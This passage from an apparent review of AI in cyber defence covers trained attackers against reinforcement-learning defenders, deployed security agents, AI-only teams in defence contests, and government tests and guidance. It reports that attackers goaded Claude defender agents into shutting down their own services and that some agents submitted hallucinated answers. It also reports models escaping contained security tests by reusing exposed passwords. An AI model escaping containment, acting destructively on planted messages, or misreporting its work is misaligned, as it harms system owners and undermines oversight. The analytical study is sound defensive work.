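The small policies trained by reinforcement learning do not read text, so planted instructions cannot affect them. An attacker can instead look for situations they handle badly. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write attack strategies, rewarding those that worked against a particular defender. The defenders did not change during the experiment.

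| CAGE 4 defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained by the researchers | −202 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −2,242 |
| A simpler team of learned policies | −171 | −1,717 |

Masukawa and colleagues trained language-model attackers by letting them practise against the exact defender they would face. On average, the defenders lost 628% more points against these attackers than against the standard attacker. Without this training, the same language model increased losses by 183%. A language model is not always necessary, since the hand-written attacker from Rice and colleagues' audit hurt H-MARL Expert just as much. An attacker on a real network would rarely have a copy of the defender to practise against, unless the organisation used a published policy.

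In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) used CAGE 2 to measure how much of a defence's performance retraining recovers. They gave the attacker new abilities to flood a service with traffic and to use an exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained an attacker to use these against KEEP, then retrained KEEP against a mixture of that attacker and the two original scripted attackers.

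| Attacker | KEEP before retraining | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with both new abilities | −894.1 | −39.7 |
| B-line | −14.9 | −21.2 |
| Meander | −16.8 | −18.8 |

Retraining the defender reduced the trained attacker's disruption of the operational server from 63% of steps to none, but the defender then scored slightly worse against the old scripts. When the attacker had only the quieter exploit, retraining reduced disruption from 71% of steps to 8%.

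Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the attacker it had just practised on, and did not train a new attacker against it. The experiment therefore shows that the defender can recover from a known attack, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a new one. Somebody also had to think of the new abilities and add them to the simulator first.

Training against several attackers may help a defence handle unfamiliar ones. King and colleagues found that KEEP did slightly better against Meander after training on both CAGE 2 scripts than after training on Meander alone. For language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training an attacking model and a varied group of defending models together made the defenders more resistant to prompt injection, including in tests kept out of training. Attackers trained without that competition were effective mainly against the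 one defender they had trained on. In *PIPETTE* (2026), one method of generating attacks succeeded about twice as often as another against the same model (69% versus 33%), but a larger number of successful attacks in the training data did not necessarily make the retrained model more robust.

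## What is known from use on real networks?

Security teams already use AI on live networks, but published accounts mostly describe work done before a response, such as sorting alerts, gathering evidence and drafting rules or reports. Fixed playbooks carry out routine automatic responses. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have so far run only on test equipment, in the British demonstrations described below.

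### What runs in production

Much of the evidence on deployed systems comes from the companies that sell or run them. Darktrace, a British security company, describes an intrusion in which its Cyber AI Analyst combined scattered events into one incident for the defenders. The program also added to the incident other users who had followed a suspicious link after a round of outgoing phishing emails. One case shows that the product can do this, but not how often it misses a connection or joins unrelated events.

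IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (2026) names Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the organisations whose security teams use groups of AI agents to detect, isolate and patch threats "in hours instead of days". Isolation is a response, so at least some of these agents may do more than advise. But the text is publicity for a longer report and gives no measurements. It mentions human oversight but not whether a person approves each isolation.

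InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system in a large telecoms operator's 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. Several agents exchange tasks through the open standard A2A and reach outside tools through another, MCP. According to the article, the system cut the average times to detect and respond to incidents by 40%, and cut the human work required to a twelfth of its previous level. The article argues that triage is rarely the bottleneck in an experienced team, and that keeping detection rules up to date is harder because attackers' methods change faster than people can write rules.

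The 40% reduction appears to come from comparing the operator with its own past, without a control group. An average can also fall a long way without any serious intrusion ending sooner. For example, if a team handles nine routine incidents that take an hour each and one serious intrusion that takes ten hours, the average is 1.9 hours. If software cuts each routine incident to ten minutes and leaves the serious one unchanged, the average drops to 1.15 hours, a reduction of about 40%. A better test would randomly assign incidents to analysts with and without the system and report serious incidents separately. It would also count false alarms, because writing rules faster can also mean writing more bad ones.

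Benchmarks control the conditions better than use on real networks does, but they leave out the organisation. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in April 2026, cite two defensive benchmarks, CTIBench and CyberSOCEval, as evidence that reasoning models gain less in security than in mathematics or coding. Another benchmark they cite found that models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% on tasks that required several steps against an opponent. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are dated, but the gap is still a reason to distrust multiple-choice results as a way to predict performance in a security operations centre.

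The rule-breaking plans that Barbieri and colleagues found are closer to field evidence because the incidents came from a real company, but nobody carried out the plans.

Government advice is also cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, says agentic AI (software that takes a series of actions on its own to pursue a goal) can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but warns that misuse can disrupt services.

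### The British research programme

Learned response policies have come closest to real use in Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a programme that Britain's Dstl funded from March 2022 to March 2025. It aimed to protect military equipment that has no security expert nearby. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the concepts research. The programme's defenders are small reinforcement-learning policies, not foundation models.

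One early project tested a PPO defender in the PrimAITE simulator against a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic. For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule-based defender with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The learned defender earned a higher average reward than the rule-based one in only about half of the cases, so the programme's general claim to have beaten expert rules needs some qualification.

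The learned defender had a clearer advantage in adapting to change. It reached near-perfect performance soon after the researchers gave it more defensive actions, whereas rewriting the rules to use those actions would have taken too much work to be practical. It also coped with an accidental fault in the network's configuration that the rules missed.

A second project defended a simulated ship's control system, including propulsion and chilled water. Defenders working as a team won more than 95% of the time even when they saw only 75% of the alerts, while a single defender rarely won. This result is useful for networks with poor monitoring, but it came from a simulator in which the attackers followed two programmed strategies.

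Two demonstrations used real equipment. In one, a "first aid" system for people without security training ran on a test network of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. The researchers launched a real attack against it and judged its actions comparable to those of a human defender. Frazer-Nash publicised the other demonstration most. Its *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) announced a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The ship project had planned to move to a test rig with real hardware that year, so this may be that project's work.

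The announcement gives no success rate and no comparison with a playbook or a human team. The announcement is some evidence against the claim by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that such policies do not transfer to production systems, although the equipment was not in production. Frazer-Nash says the programme showed feasibility and identified the main challenges for operational use, which is a more modest claim than readiness.

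### AI teams in live defence contests

Contests are closer to real conditions in one respect, because the attackers are skilled people who react to the defender. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep a network running and complete business tasks for the organisers while experienced hackers attack it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has entered teams consisting only of AI agents.

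| Contest | Defender | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | Claude | The organisers, who attacked Claude less heavily than the human teams | 10th of 28 |
| Western regional final, March 2026 | 30 to 40 Claude agents | About 30 people over two days, some directing Claude agents | 5th of 9 |
| National final, April 2026 | Up to 32 Claude agents | Two professionals directing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent | 7th of 11 |

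The first result comes from Anthropic and the last from The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The placings do not form a trend, because the models and their opponents both got stronger. In the national final, the agents beat four student teams that had qualified through regional contests, but there were up to 32 agents, compared with eight students on each team.

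The regional final is the most informative because one of the attackers described it in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026). Claude's team did worse than most student teams at keeping services running. It made up some of the difference on the business tasks, where Qweary believes it submitted more answers than all the other teams combined. The organisers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, hallucinatory or incomplete.

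The agents also damaged their own network. They had printed a message boasting that they had found the attackers' control server and several hidden accounts. The attackers replied that it was the wrong server and suggested that Claude look more closely at its own services and files. Another attacker then took down the team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring services, then started shutting some of them down, apparently because they believed the attackers had tampered with them. They eventually corrected the mistake, but many services recovered slowly.

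This is a live but uncontrolled example of attackers provoking a defence into doing their work for them. Qweary built the attack tool used in the contest, so is hardly a neutral source, and the router failure may have contributed. Even so, the message contained no command and required no access to the agents' instructions. Qweary had also planted an easily found hidden account as a decoy, hoping that the agents would remove it and treat the network as secure while better-hidden access survived.

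The attackers' agents made mistakes as well. In the national final, one of them installed malicious software on its own operator's laptop to learn what the software did. Another, working while its operator was at lunch, noticed that a team had installed new software, found the default password and broke in. An attacker can tolerate some mistakes in exchange for successes like this, but a defender's mistake can take down systems that people are using.

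### How strong are current attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. By December, in every completed run, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in.

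Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps. The models generated hypotheses, ran experiments, and repaired or wrote their own tools. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

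AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may do worse. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The result is strong evidence that good configuration alone will not keep such a model out, but the test did not measure how the model would fare against a defender who responds. Fifteen hours is much longer than the one to two hours that the slowest language-model planners needed for a full recovery plan. An active defence would therefore have had time to act if it noticed the intruder early, though a test without defenders cannot show whether it would have.

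RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of AI attackers should include active defenders. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Incomplete clean-up is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, because the next attacker can start from whatever the last one left behind.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a group of attacking agents that searched a real university network of 8,000 hosts for weaknesses and did better than nine of the ten human testers. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies also reached real systems during security tests that were supposed to stay contained, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Yet *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were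 issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in observed attacks.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without an AI defender. The defender also slowed the attacker's progress on the enterprise network by a factor of three. In another scenario, modelled on a military intelligence operation, the attacker took over all 16 hosts without a defender and none with one.

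On the test platform that includes the 30-host network, the small model alias2-mini captured none of the target files as an attacker but matched Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender. This may mean that defending takes less skill than attacking. It may equally mean that defenders could score well by blocking traffic, which takes little skill, since they lost no points when their firewalls made every server unreachable.

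*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents into 23 attack-and-defence contests and counted lost services. In these contests, each side has to protect its own machine while trying to break into the other's.

| What counts as success | Success rate | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 28.3% | 13 of 46 |
| Defender patches a weakness | 54.3% | 25 of 46 |
| Defender patches and keeps the service available | 23.9% | 11 of 46 |
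| Defender prevents every intrusion | 15.2% | 7 of 46 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages, which all fit a total of 46, or two agents per contest. Defenders had a statistically significant lead over attackers when any patch counted, but not when the service also had to stay up. The study presents this as evidence against the idea that AI favours attackers, but it had too few trials to distinguish an even contest from a moderate advantage for either side. It gives firmer evidence that more than half of the defenders' apparent successes failed the availability requirement.

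### Should software act without approval?

In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, argued for caution in *One does not simply defend agentically*. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin summarises the argument in three steps.

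1. An attacker gets a clear signal of success. The exploit works, or the malicious software calls home. Automated tools do well with signals like this, because they can try, check and try again. Defence often has no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain a careful intruder.
2. A failed attack usually leaves the attacker no worse off, while a defender acts on live systems. A patch can take down the software that staff use to connect from home, and a firewall rule can break a business function.
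3. Because success is hard to measure and failure is expensive, a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. To a company's board, a botched defence that takes down its computers may look much like an attack that does the same.

Chismon concludes that agentic defence is not ready to be relied on and that making its actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and continuing to improve security in the traditional way.

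The contest results support the second step. The simulator results support the first, since a defender that isolates everything can earn an excellent score. The first step is less convincing for some tasks. A recovery team can check whether a restored server works, and a decoy that somebody touches is a fairly clear sign of an intruder, so automation may be safer for those tasks than for deciding whether a strange login is an attack.

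By contrast, Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" because autonomous systems can detect and fix threats at machine speed. The NCSC accepts much of the premise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agency wrote in July that attack steps that once took weeks can now take minutes, leaving defenders less time to detect and contain them. Waiting for approval could therefore give attackers time to lock files before defenders respond.

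Part of the disagreement can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the harm from acting on a false one, and *L* the extra harm from waiting for approval when it is real. Suppose the person who approves always judges correctly. Acting at once is then better on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In an invented example, cutting off an office laptop by mistake wastes $50 of somebody's time, and waiting during a real attack adds $5,000 of damage. Software should then act on any alert with more than about a 1% chance of being real. For a hospital's booking server, a mistake might cause $20,000 of disruption and a delay $50,000 of damage, so the threshold is about 29%. About 1% of the detector's alerts in the earlier base-rate example were real, which would barely justify isolating the laptop and would fall far short of the threshold for the server.

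Faster attacks raise *L* and better detection raises *p*, and both favour acting at once. Chismon argues that *C* can be very large and that nobody knows it in advance. An attacker can also lower *p* by triggering false alerts, and can choose a moment when an outage would do the most harm.

The NCSC post lists five factors for judging how risky an automatic action is: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table gives illustrative ratings for two actions on these factors.

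| Factor | Isolate one office laptop | Make every firewall refuse connections by default |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One machine | The whole network |
| Impact | One person stops working | Any service may stop |
| Criticality | Low, unless the laptop controls something important | High, because the network includes essential servers |
| Predictability | High | Low, since few organisations know every connection they depend on |
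| Reversibility | Reconnect it in minutes | Difficult if the administrators have locked themselves out |

Both sides could accept automatic isolation of the laptop, and the evidence from AI defenders is good reason not to let them change the firewall. The dispute is about actions in between, such as disabling an administrator's account at night, when the person to ask is asleep.

*Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the NCSC's own programme to develop agentic detection, analysis and response, the kind of system the NCSC warns about. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would work much faster than people but within limits set by the networks' owners, government bodies or regulators, and that the first trials would be with defenders in government and critical sectors. Both the benefit of a fast response and the damage from a wrong one could be greatest there, so the limits will matter at least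 as much as the agents' skill.
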